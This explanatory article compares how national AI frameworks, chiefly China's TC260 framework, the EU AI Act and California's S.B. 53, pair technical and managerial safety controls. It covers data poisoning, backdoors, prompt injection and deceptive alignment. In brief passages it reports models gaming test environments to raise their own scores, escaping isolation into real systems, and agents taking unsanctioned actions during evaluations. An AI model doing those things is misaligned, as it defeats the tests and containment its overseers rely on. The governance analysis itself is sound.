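# Technical and managerial controls for AI safety: how national frameworks govern data, compute, models and services

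## What technical and managerial controls are, and which national frameworks set them

AI safety controls are measures that organisations take, often because a government asks them to, to keep AI systems from doing harm. Technical controls apply to the system itself and include filtering training data, securing servers and testing the model. Managerial controls apply to the organisation around it, such as assigning responsibility, keeping records and telling the authorities when something goes wrong. Since about 2020 governments have published general sets of such controls, and by late 2026 China, the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and India all had at least one. The sets differ less in content than in legal force, which ranges from advice to statute.

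China's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) works as a checklist for a company that trains a chatbot. It includes technical and managerial controls for each step of the company's work: collecting text, renting computing power from a cloud firm, releasing the finished model, and running a public chat service on it. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, issued the framework in September 2024, and it is the source for everything in the next two paragraphs.

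The company's engineers strip the training data of sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on missiles. Its managers set up a data security procedure and confirm where the data came from and that the company acquired it lawfully. On the rented computers, engineers encrypt the data and configure the defences of the training environment. Managers check how secure the supply of chips, software and computing infrastructure is, and track flaws that turn up later.

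The team then tests the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can't affect anything outside. It writes a detailed report on the problems it found and proposes improvements. Once the chat service opens to the public, engineers remove features that people might abuse, and the company promptly reports any incident to the authorities.

A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. Technical controls, such as filtering, encryption, sandbox testing and removing features, are applied directly to the data, hardware, model or service. Managerial controls, such as assigning responsibility, documenting, auditing, training employees and reporting, are carried out through an organisation's staff and paperwork. Controls apply to four layers: data, compute (computing power and the facilities that supply it), models and services.

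The line between technical and managerial controls is not always clear. TC260's chapter on technological measures includes the supplier check above and advice to obey export controls when providing models abroad, which is legal work. Its governance chapter includes digital certificates for labelling public AI systems, which are technical. It helps to classify a control by what it acts on. Sandbox testing is technical because it is done on the model, even if it leaves the model unchanged, whereas the test report is managerial because it affects only what the organisation knows.

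Some managerial duties have no technical content. Under Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many distinct tasks and be built into many products), a developer that signs the code has a committee of its management body, or another suitable independent body, oversee how it manages its most serious risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares that measure with company practice. At OpenAI, a board committee on safety and security receives information about decisions and "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action". Google DeepMind relies on bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Such a committee prevents harm only if the people doing the technical work give it accurate information and it then uses its power. Much of the argument about AI rules therefore concerns how to connect managerial and technical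 controls.

Both developers and deployers have to apply these controls. The chatbot company is a developer, the organisation that builds a model. If a bank licenses the chatbot for its help desk, the bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to others without having built it. Legal texts name these roles inconsistently. In EU law, a "provider" places a model or system on the market and is usually the developer, whereas a "service provider" in the Chinese Framework 1.0 runs the service for users and may well be a deployer. TC260 also expects the service provider to review the developer's statement of responsibility, so that the chain of responsibility includes any other AI model inside the product.

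### Safety, security and *anquan*

In English-language AI policy, safety concerns harm caused by the system, and security concerns harm that attackers do to it. For example, a chatbot's wrong advice on the dose of a medicine is a safety failure, while the theft of model weights is a security failure. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

NIST, the US standards agency, drew the line in about the same place when it announced the findings of a workshop on incidents in November 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) names cybersecurity attacks that target systems, and then, as a separate group, harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the bulletin's term where older NIST documents have AI.)

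Security measures count as controls on harm from AI because a security failure can easily lead to a safety failure. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters that the developer put around its own service. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes another example under injection attacks, in which an attacker exploits a security flaw by putting malicious instructions in the input, steers the model past its guardrails and gets it to produce illegal content.

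A newer kind of case fits neither word well. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their own scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems outside. For the victim this is an ordinary security breach, but for the developer it is a malfunction, because no attacker was involved.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". On the cover of version 3.0, it appears as "Safety" in the title and as the "security" in "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. For the 2024 title, TC260 itself used "Safety", while Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) and the law firm note Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* used "security".

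Neither "safety" nor "security" is a mistranslation. The risks in version 1.0 include safety matters such as biased output and hallucination (a model presenting something untrue as fact), as well as stolen parameters and planted backdoors. They also include foreign export restrictions that cut off the supply of chips, which English speakers would call a matter of economic or national security. So when a Chinese rule calls for a "safety assessment" or a "security assessment", one can infer very little from the English term and has to look at what the assessment tests.

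English usage isn't stable either. In February 2025, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and turned its public mandate towards serious security risks (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Those risks include help with chemical and biological weapons, which counts as a safety risk under the definitions above because the harm comes from the system.

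### Where the four layers come from

The four layers are based on the Chinese Framework 1.0, in which TC260 proposed technical countermeasures for five areas: models and algorithms, training data, computing facilities, products and services, and application scenarios. Application scenarios don't need a separate layer for comparing countries, because a scenario such as a hospital ward or a power grid is a place where a service runs, and most controls on it are controls on the service.

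Grouping organisations that use AI with service operators loses some detail. TC260 has separate advice for organisations that use AI in government, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect people's health and safety. For example, it advises them to audit their systems regularly and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A rule for service operators in general might not mention either measure.

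TC260 put the technical measures themselves under four headings:

- Secure software development: developers follow security standards from design through to maintenance, to remove as many flaws and discriminatory tendencies as they can.
- Data quality improvement: they use truthful, diverse training data from legitimate sources and promptly filter out what is wrong or biased.
- Secure construction and operations: operators keep computing platforms running without interruption, and defend platforms that host many models so that an attack on the platform doesn't reach the models.
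- Evaluation, with monitoring and reinforcement: people test the system, watch it for trouble, and strengthen it where it proves weak.

The first three headings roughly correspond to models, data and compute, and the fourth applies at every layer. This mapping is an inference, because TC260 names the headings in a single sentence of its outline and arranges the detailed chapter by type of risk.

The best reason to keep the layers apart is that different organisations control them. The chatbot company can filter its own data, but it can't repair the cloud firm's chips. A control at one layer may also have no effect at another. If the company publishes its model weights, cutting features from its chat service doesn't affect copies on other people's machines. Filtering the training data still has some effect on those copies, at least until somebody trains the missing material back in. TC260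 points out in version 3.0 that others may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that no single update can repair every copy. It had already warned in version 1.0 that a security flaw in a foundation model passes to the models that other companies build from it.

Version 3.0 no longer matches the four layers exactly. It lists models and algorithms separately, and it groups computing facilities with the "operating environment", which includes software frameworks and the plug-ins that AI agents use. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems. Agents and robots also have their own entries among the application risks. An agent's memory is data, its planning comes from the model and its tools belong to a service, so one faulty agent can cause problems at three layers at once.

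Outside China, governments mostly sort their rules by criteria other than layer. Under the EU AI Act, duties depend on the type of system and the company's role. The UK government asks its existing regulators to apply five broad principles, from safety and security to redress, within their current powers. Sorting these rules by layer takes them out of their original order, but it makes it easier to see when a country has many rules on services and almost none on compute.

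### The main instruments

TC260 has published a new version of its framework every September since 2024. The second version's rewritten guidelines follow the life cycle of an AI system, with technical recommendations for each stage, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, the European standards expert in China. The third version has much more on agents. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body, so its advice matters even without a penalty for ignoring it.

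The other governments' main instruments stand beside the Chinese Framework in the table, with their status in late 2026.

| Place | Instrument | Issuer | Date | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 | TC260 | September 2024, 2025, 2026 | No |
| EU | AI Act | European Parliament and Council | In force August 2024, amended 2026 | Yes, in stages until August 2028 |
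| EU | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission, with independent experts | July 2025 | No; a voluntary aid to complying with the Act |
| US (federal) | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST | January 2023 | No; under revision |
| California | Transparency in Frontier AI Act (S.B. 53) | State legislature | Signed September 2025 | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | State legislature | Signed December 2025 | Yes, from January 2027 |
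| UK | Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | January 2025 | No |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | National Assembly | Enacted January 2025 | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | National Diet | In full force September 2025 | A statute, without fines for companies |
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business 1.2 | Government ministries | March 2026 | No |
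| Singapore | Model frameworks for AI, generative AI and agentic AI | Data protection and media authorities | 2020, 2024, January 2026 | No |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | November 2025 | No |

The last column needs careful reading. Prabhakar and colleagues, who compared these eight jurisdictions as of 15 August 2026, warn against judging a country by its best-known document. Voluntary guidance may explain a practice in more detail than a statute does, but companies are free to ignore it. Even a statute may give the government only limited enforcement powers. Under Japan's Act, the government can request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose non-compliance, but it can't fine a private company.

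The table's "No" for China is correct for the framework, but it could mislead more than any other entry. China also has binding rules on AI, which companies must obey whether or not they follow the framework. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state-television interview republished by a Hangzhou news site, the law scholar Wen Yuheng says version 3.0 is not mandatory law but resembles a ruler that regulators can measure a company against. Since 2022 Chinese authorities have issued measures on synthetic media, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content, and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI from January 2026. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also lists interim measures on human-like chat services from April 2026.

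The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, and its revision is partly political. According to a notice on the document, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Goswami, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *State of AI Governance, 2025*, describe the states as having taken over as the main regulators, and they expected long court fights over a December 2025 presidential order that challenges state authority. Congress may still act. By June 2026 there was a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, and a new executive order on advanced AI. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, mentions both as the background to OpenAI's own proposal for a federal framework. Of all the rows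 in the table, California's and New York's look most likely to change.

One advantage of the voluntary documents is speed. TC260 produced three versions in two years, and Singapore had a framework for agents out by January 2026. The EU, by contrast, had to pass a second regulation to change the AI Act's timetable, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The Code of Practice fills only some of that gap for general-purpose models. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's researchers last updated in October 2026, notes that only a harmonised standard, a European technical standard with special legal status, gives a company the presumption that it complies, so signing the Code does not.

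Large developers have to deal with several of these instruments at once. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices line up with two of them, California's binding Act and the EU's voluntary Code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's contents page has separate entries for safety mitigations, security risk management and the allocation of responsibility for managing risk.

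## How frameworks tie technical measures to management duties

In a pairing, a framework ties a technical measure to a managerial duty meant to ensure that somebody carries out the measure. Suppose a regulator tells a chatbot company to filter its training data. An engineer writes the filter, but a colleague trains the next model on an unfiltered copy, and nobody notices. A pairing would add a person responsible for the filter, a record of when it ran, or an outsider entitled to see that record.

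Frameworks pair technical measures with management duties in four ways. China's committee TC260 starts from a table of risks. EU lawmakers set requirements for a product and also require the company that makes it to have a management system. In California, and under the EU's Code of Practice, developers write their own commitments and then have to keep them. NIST and the international standards organisations ISO and IEC publish catalogues for companies to choose from.

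Data poisoning is a useful case for comparing the frameworks. An attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. For example, someone might edit web pages that a company is about to collect so that its chatbot recommends a worthless medicine. Filters catch only some poisoned text because it can look like ordinary text. Protection therefore depends heavily on whether the company knows where its data came from and on what it does when it discovers the poisoning.

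### China's table of risks

At the end of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is a table of 26 risks. Beside the risks stand technical countermeasures, and beside each group of risks stand governance measures. Guidelines for developers, service providers and users fill a separate chapter. For data poisoning, the steps run as follows:

1. TC260 classifies the risk. It treats poisoning as an "inherent" risk, one that comes from the technology and not from how people use it. Poisoning shares an entry with improper content, such as false, biased or infringing text. TC260 explains that tampering can disturb the model's probability distribution (the odds it gives to possible outputs) and so make it less accurate.
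2. The table refers to five technical countermeasures. Developers should respect intellectual property, keep weapons material out of the training data, follow data protection standards, use truthful and diverse data from legitimate sources while filtering out what is wrong, and obey the rules on cross-border data and exports.
3. TC260 adds one governance measure, better regulations on data security and personal information. The same measure covers the three other data risks.
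4. The guidelines tell each actor what to do. Developers should know the sources of their data, test samples of it, keep track of dataset versions, and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. Service providers should report vulnerabilities to the authorities.

Only one of the five countermeasures, the advice on legitimate sources and filtering, directly addresses poisoning. Those on copyright and weapons data address the "improper content" half of the entry, and export rules don't clearly help with either half. The most useful advice may be to keep the ability to go back to an earlier version, because a company may well discover the poisoning after release. But TC260 put that advice in the guidelines, which have no column in the table, so anyone working from the table alone would miss it.

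In some other rows, the countermeasure fits the risk less well. For the risk that people use AI to attack computer networks, the countermeasure is a mechanism to prevent tampering with the model, which doesn't protect the networks under attack. For the risk that AI becomes uncontrollable, TC260 refers to emergency measures for systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors.

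The governance column is even less specific. It lists the same five measures, including training specialists and international cooperation, for all thirteen risks from AI applications. Most of these measures are the state's responsibility, so they can't ensure that a particular company runs a particular filter. The duties that could ensure this are in the guidelines, and the reader has to connect them to the countermeasures.

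Sheehan and Singer describe the pairing of specific risks with technical countermeasures as the core of version 2.0, which is a fair description of version 1.0 as well. Technical measures are tied less closely to managers' duties than to risks.

A company that follows version 1.0 also has to set every number itself, because TC260 recommends filtering "in a timely manner" and testing "regularly" without giving error rates or intervals. TC260 intended to supply such details through standards, and four months after releasing version 1.0 it published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework. According to Sheehan and Singer, the standards on labelling AI-generated content were final and in effect by October 2025.

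### What changed between versions 1.0 and 3.0

TC260's principle of joining technology and management hardly changed between version 1.0 and version 3.0, and it is numbered 1.3 in both. In the 2026 wording, TC260 calls for combining technical responses with comprehensive governance throughout research, development and use. It also calls for clear responsibilities for developers, service providers and users, backed by government supervision, industry self-regulation and public scrutiny.

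CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report that the national radio broadcaster republished, describes governance under version 3.0 as having to walk on "two legs". The technical leg covers testing, recognising content and tracing it to its source. The management leg covers holding companies responsible and improving their internal rules and emergency procedures, so that they can find, locate and deal with a problem. The metaphor is the journalists' own, but it fits the framework's text. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) had already described version 2.0 as balancing technical and managerial safeguards.

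TC260 changed the structure much more than the principle. Version 1.0 divided risks into those from the technology and those from its applications. In version 2.0, the committee added a third class for wider effects, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies, and introduced five grades of risk. It also included an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, and Sheehan and Singer point out that human control comes first among them. For extreme situations, the committee suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control".

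The guidelines also changed. Version 1.0 organizes them by actor, so a developer and a hospital read different lists. A life-cycle arrangement later replaced these lists, and in version 3.0 it has four stages: developing the model, building and deploying the application, operating it, and using it. SESEC expects this arrangement to leave fewer gaps and to better match how companies make products. However, a cloud firm, a developer and a deployer may all help operate one chatbot, and an instruction for that stage works only if they agree on which of them should act.

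In version 3.0, TC260 regrouped the ten governance measures of 2024 under five headings. One of them concerns regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, not the isolated test environments that engineers call sandboxes. The committee also added an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which at about nine pages in Chinese is the longest of the three appendices. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains the new emphasis by saying that models have gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what they do in software now affects the physical world. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the framework kept the same order of risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance.

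Version 3.0 gives data poisoning its own entry and broadens it to include tampering after release, either with the knowledge bases and web pages that a model consults or with an AI agent's memory. Filtering the training set does not prevent these attacks because they happen later. TC260 also added a management failure, poor record-keeping, to its list of technical risks as a separate risk. A developer that keeps no record of its training data therefore has a data risk even if nothing in the data is wrong.

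Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, says in the CNR report that China urgently needs routine professional testing for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components.

### EU product requirements and the quality management system

The EU AI Act follows the pattern of European product-safety law, which requires a maker of medical devices, for example, to have both a safe device and sound internal procedures. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems, which are those that serve a listed sensitive purpose or form a safety part of a regulated product. These requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system,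 meaning documented policies, procedures and responsibilities that ensure compliance.

Under Article 9, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, one of the listed purposes, must identify the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights from both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must first remove or reduce those risks through the software's design as far as is technically feasible, then add safeguards against what remains, and finally give employers information and, where appropriate, training. Before the sale, it must test the software against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Afterwards, it must update its risk analysis with what it learns from the product in use.

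Several of the thirteen items in Article 17 refer directly to this work. The company needs written procedures for testing, including how often it tests, and for managing data, including collection, labelling and filtering. Two other items are the Article 9 risk management process and the reporting of serious incidents. The last item is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

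The EU AI Act covers data poisoning with both a technical and a management duty. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data. Article 17 requires a written data procedure and somebody responsible for it. An inspector who finds no defence against poisoning can ask for the procedure and then for the person responsible. Both duties fall on the same company, whereas TC260's table assigns the governance measure for poisoning to regulators.

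Articles 9 to 15 include both technical and managerial controls. Risk management and technical documentation are managerial if controls are classified by what they act on, because they affect what the company knows and decides. The data article is mixed, since it covers both the quality of the datasets and the practices for governing them. The Act itself separates duties concerning the product from duties concerning the company, and this division only partly matches the one between technical and managerial controls.

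The main advantage of keeping the duties separate is that a provider with perfect procedures still breaks the law if its system isn't robust enough. But the provider makes most of the hard judgements. It initially decides which remaining risks are acceptable, what accuracy is appropriate and how representative the data must be. Harmonised standards should narrow these choices. Article 17 also lets smaller companies have simpler quality management systems, as long as the level of protection stays the same.

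### Commitments that developers write themselves

Lawmakers in the EU and California based their rules for the most capable models on safety frameworks, which developers were already writing. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish one.

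Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, is a typical example. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without precautions. The company tests how close a model is to each level and applies mitigations accordingly. The framework covers misuse by people and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to cooperate while pursuing other goals.

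Such a document ties technical measures to management duties through a conditional promise to apply a safeguard if a test gives a certain result. The test and the safeguard, such as tighter security for the model weights, are technical measures. Managers must review the result and act on it. The result has no consequences if nobody has the authority to delay a release.

The EU's Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third contains ten commitments and applies only to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models. A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, then identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. The next two commitments are to implement safety and security mitigations. The remaining four are managerial: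 reporting on each model, allocating responsibility, reporting serious incidents, and keeping documentation.

California's S.B. 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it on its website, and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased weights. Another topic is the internal governance that ensures the developer carries out the rest, so the same public document contains both technical and managerial commitments. The developer may not make false or misleading statements about how it implements the framework.

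California's S.B. 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks, though they may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. In Europe, signatories of the Code give the full framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They publish a summary only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

Developers have more freedom here than under the EU's product requirements, since they choose the thresholds themselves. This gives them an incentive to promise little, because they then have fewer commitments to break. To limit this problem, the Code has signatories define their risk tiers in measurable terms, justify them, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. In California, a developer can change its framework at any time, but it must publish a material change within 30 days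 and give its reasons. The main check is therefore embarrassment, which probably works better on companies that journalists and researchers watch closely.

The forms also differ in scope. S.B. 53 concerns catastrophic risk, and none of its ten topics is training data. A developer could write a complete framework without mentioning data poisoning, unless it believed poisoned data might lead to a catastrophe, for instance by planting a backdoor in a model with dangerous abilities.

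### Voluntary catalogues from NIST and ISO

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 is a list of outcomes under four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and organisational culture, and applies throughout. *Map* means establishing what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. *Measure* means testing and tracking those risks, and *manage* means ranking them, acting on them and deciding whether to go ahead. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 more specific outcomes, and recommends starting with *govern* and then *map*.

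NIST mentions data poisoning as a common security concern. The closest outcome in its framework, under the Measure function, is that the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. An outcome under the Govern function covers documenting roles and responsibilities. NIST leaves it to the company to connect the two and record that a named person evaluates the system for poisoning before each release. NIST also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so two companies could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

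ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is stricter about the connection. Its main clauses are requirements for managing AI, and they cover leadership, planning, resources, operation, internal audit and improvement. An annex contains 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, the origin of data, event logs and suppliers. The company links the two parts in four steps:

1. It assesses the risks of its AI systems.
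2. It chooses controls for those risks, from the annex or elsewhere.
3. It compares its choice with the annex to make sure that it hasn't overlooked a necessary control.
4. It writes a "statement of applicability", in which it justifies each control it has included and each one it has left out.

A company can therefore omit the control on the origin of data, but only if it gives a written reason that an auditor will read. NIST's framework has no such statement. However, the auditor certifies the management system, not the AI. A certificate is evidence that the company has a working procedure for choosing and reviewing controls, but its chatbot may still be poor. The company also decides which of its activities the certificate covers.

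### Singapore, Japan and the UK

All three countries mainly use voluntary catalogues, with some features of the other forms.

Singapore's 2020 model framework covers internal governance, human involvement in decisions, operations, and communication with the people affected. In its 2026 framework for agents, one heading covers making humans meaningfully accountable and another covers technical controls and processes, which is close to the division between managerial and technical controls. With Singapore's testing tool, AI Verify, a company runs technical tests on its model and then answers questions about its processes, with documents as evidence. This is the clearest pairing of technical and managerial controls in the voluntary group, because the test results and the evidence about management go into one report.

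Japan's AI Guidelines for Business begin with principles for everyone, then give separate advice to developers, providers of AI services and business users, much like the arrangement by actor in the Chinese Framework 1.0. The main text sets out what companies should aim for, and a long appendix gives practical examples of how to do it. Companies choose among the examples and are supposed to revise their choice as the technology changes.

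The UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI has thirteen principles, arranged by life cycle from design to disposal, and its provisions name the responsible party. It addresses data poisoning more precisely than the larger frameworks do. The Code assumes that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. It therefore says they should record how they obtained the data, including the web address and the time of collection, so that when somebody reports a poisoned page, developers can check whether it is in their dataset. This management duty compensates for the expected failure of technical measures to detect poisoning before training.

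The British government relied on published commitments from frontier developers, such as those made at the Seoul summit. South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the EU's product requirements because it requires companies responsible for "high-impact" AI to have a risk management plan, human oversight and documentation.

### Human oversight, logging and red-teaming

Some common controls are hard to classify as either technical or managerial, and human oversight is perhaps the hardest. Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the provider a technical duty to design a high-risk system so that a person can understand, override and stop it. Article 26 gives the deployer a managerial duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Because these duties fall on different companies, each can do its part properly and oversight can still fail, for example if a recruiter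 has the authority to overrule the software but only forty seconds to review each applicant.

TC260's version 1.0 adds an unusual recommendation that organisations in key sectors record and analyse cases in which people reject an AI decision. If the record showed that a hospital's doctors hadn't rejected a single recommendation in a year, managers would have a reason to find out whether the system is excellent or nobody is really checking it.

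Article 12 of the AI Act sets a technical requirement that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically. A log does not change the system's behaviour, so it limits harm only when somebody keeps it, reads it and acts on it. Most of its value depends on who reads it and when. Under the Act, providers and deployers also have a managerial duty to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

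In a red-team exercise, staff or contractors attack a system to find its faults. The exercise is a technical measure when they act on the model, for example by trying to get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. Deciding its scope beforehand and repairing the faults afterwards are managerial tasks. If the attackers instead phone an employee and try to obtain a password, they are testing the staff, and the exercise is closer to the emergency drills that TC260 lists among its governance measures.

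Classifying each part of a control is therefore better than classifying the whole control by its name. If a rule requires only "human oversight" or "red-teaming" without specifying which part a company has to do, the company will tend to do the part that is easier to document.

### What crosswalks between frameworks have found

A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework with those of another. Companies use crosswalks to avoid doing the same work twice. NIST has published several for its framework, including one with ISO/IEC 42001, one with Singapore's AI Verify (2023) and a pair with Japan's guidelines (2024). The Japanese and American officials compared terminology first and then practices, which was sensible because countries name the roles inconsistently. The crosswalks show considerable overlap on subjects such as accountability, testing and transparency.

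International standards can cover the same subjects as the EU's AI Act but serve a different purpose. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined them as a possible basis for complying with the Act. Its 2024 paper on harmonised standards found that the international standards mostly deal with risks to an organisation and its objectives, while the Act deals with risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of people outside the organisation. If a bank wrongly refuses loans to a small group of customers, the risk to the bank may be almost nil while the risk to those customers is serious. European standards bodies later drafted a separate quality management standard for Article 17 of the Act instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001.

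Crosswalks also show little about how demanding each item is. A crosswalk would match NIST's framework with the UK's cyber security code on data poisoning, though NIST's outcome is a documented evaluation of security in general, while the British provision covers details down to the web address of each page. A company that relied on this match to show that it followed the British code would miss the details that help it find poisoned data.

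OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is in effect a crosswalk between S.B. 53 and the EU Code for a single company. This was easier than matching a catalogue with a statute, because both mainly require a company to write a safety framework and follow it. One document can therefore satisfy both, provided that its commitments meet the stricter requirement on each point.

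## Which systems and companies the controls cover

Governments use two tests to decide who must apply safety controls. Under a use trigger, duties depend on what a system is for. For example, the EU treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, however simple it is. A capability trigger instead bases duties on what a model can do, whoever uses it. Because capability is hard to measure directly, lawmakers mostly go by the amount of computation used to train the model.

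Each trigger misses cases that the other catches. A hiring model that costs a few hundred dollars to train could unfairly reject thousands of people, but no capability trigger would apply to it. A use trigger may miss a general chatbot that could help someone design a pathogen, because the chatbot's purpose isn't on any list of sensitive uses. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that such capabilities arise in training, pass to every system built on the model, and aren't visible from any single application.

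Models can also do harm before anyone puts them to use. Schwab and colleagues mention accounts from July 2026 of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Even so, prohibitions in the study's twenty jurisdictions, which include the EU but not the United States or China, concern what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

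### Triggers based on use

The EU classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety part of a product, that already needs an outside check under EU law, or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

The entries are narrower than the headings. They cover credit scoring but not software that detects financial fraud, and picking a face out of a crowd but not checking that the person holding a phone is its owner. Article 6(3) also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement and must document it. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

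None of these high-risk requirements apply yet. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the law firm William Fry's note *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The European Commission published its draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk in May 2026.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar category, "high-impact" AI. It covers systems that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. Unlike the EU's list, the Korean list does not include border control or elections. A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm.

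Whether China's controls apply to a service depends more on its audience than on its purpose. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and file its algorithm if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Chinese regulators had defined such services in 2018 to include forums, chat groups, live streaming and anything else that gives the public a channel to express opinions. A chatbot open to everyone usually qualifies. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*, a note for foreign investors, counts more than 700 generative models registered by the end of 2025.

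The Chinese and European triggers can therefore give opposite results. A public chatbot for discussing films would need a filing in China but isn't high-risk in the EU. A tool that an employer uses internally to rank applicants is high-risk in the EU, but the Chinese measures on generative AI don't apply to it, because the employer doesn't offer it to the public.

### Triggers based on capability

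Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text as of 27 July 2026), the Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, the types of input and output, and how many businesses use the model.

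A much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify which models are general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it applies to models that can generate language, images or video. Developers of general-purpose models have to provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's model may have to do the same.

California's S.B. 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Any developer whose model exceeds it is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, including the safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

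New York's legislature first chose a different test. An earlier version of the RAISE Act combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of at least $100 million, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. A second tier covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if they cost at least $5 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable distilled model in January 2025. But a developer could have avoided the rule by using another technique to get the same result. Lawmakers dropped the tier, and the amended act uses the same compute and revenue tests as California's.

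South Korea also has a capability trigger. The decree under its AI Basic Act sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions on how advanced the system is and how serious its effects could be. Developers of such systems must assess and reduce the risks throughout a system's life, monitor it for incidents, and send the results to the ministry.

### A worked example

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

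FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

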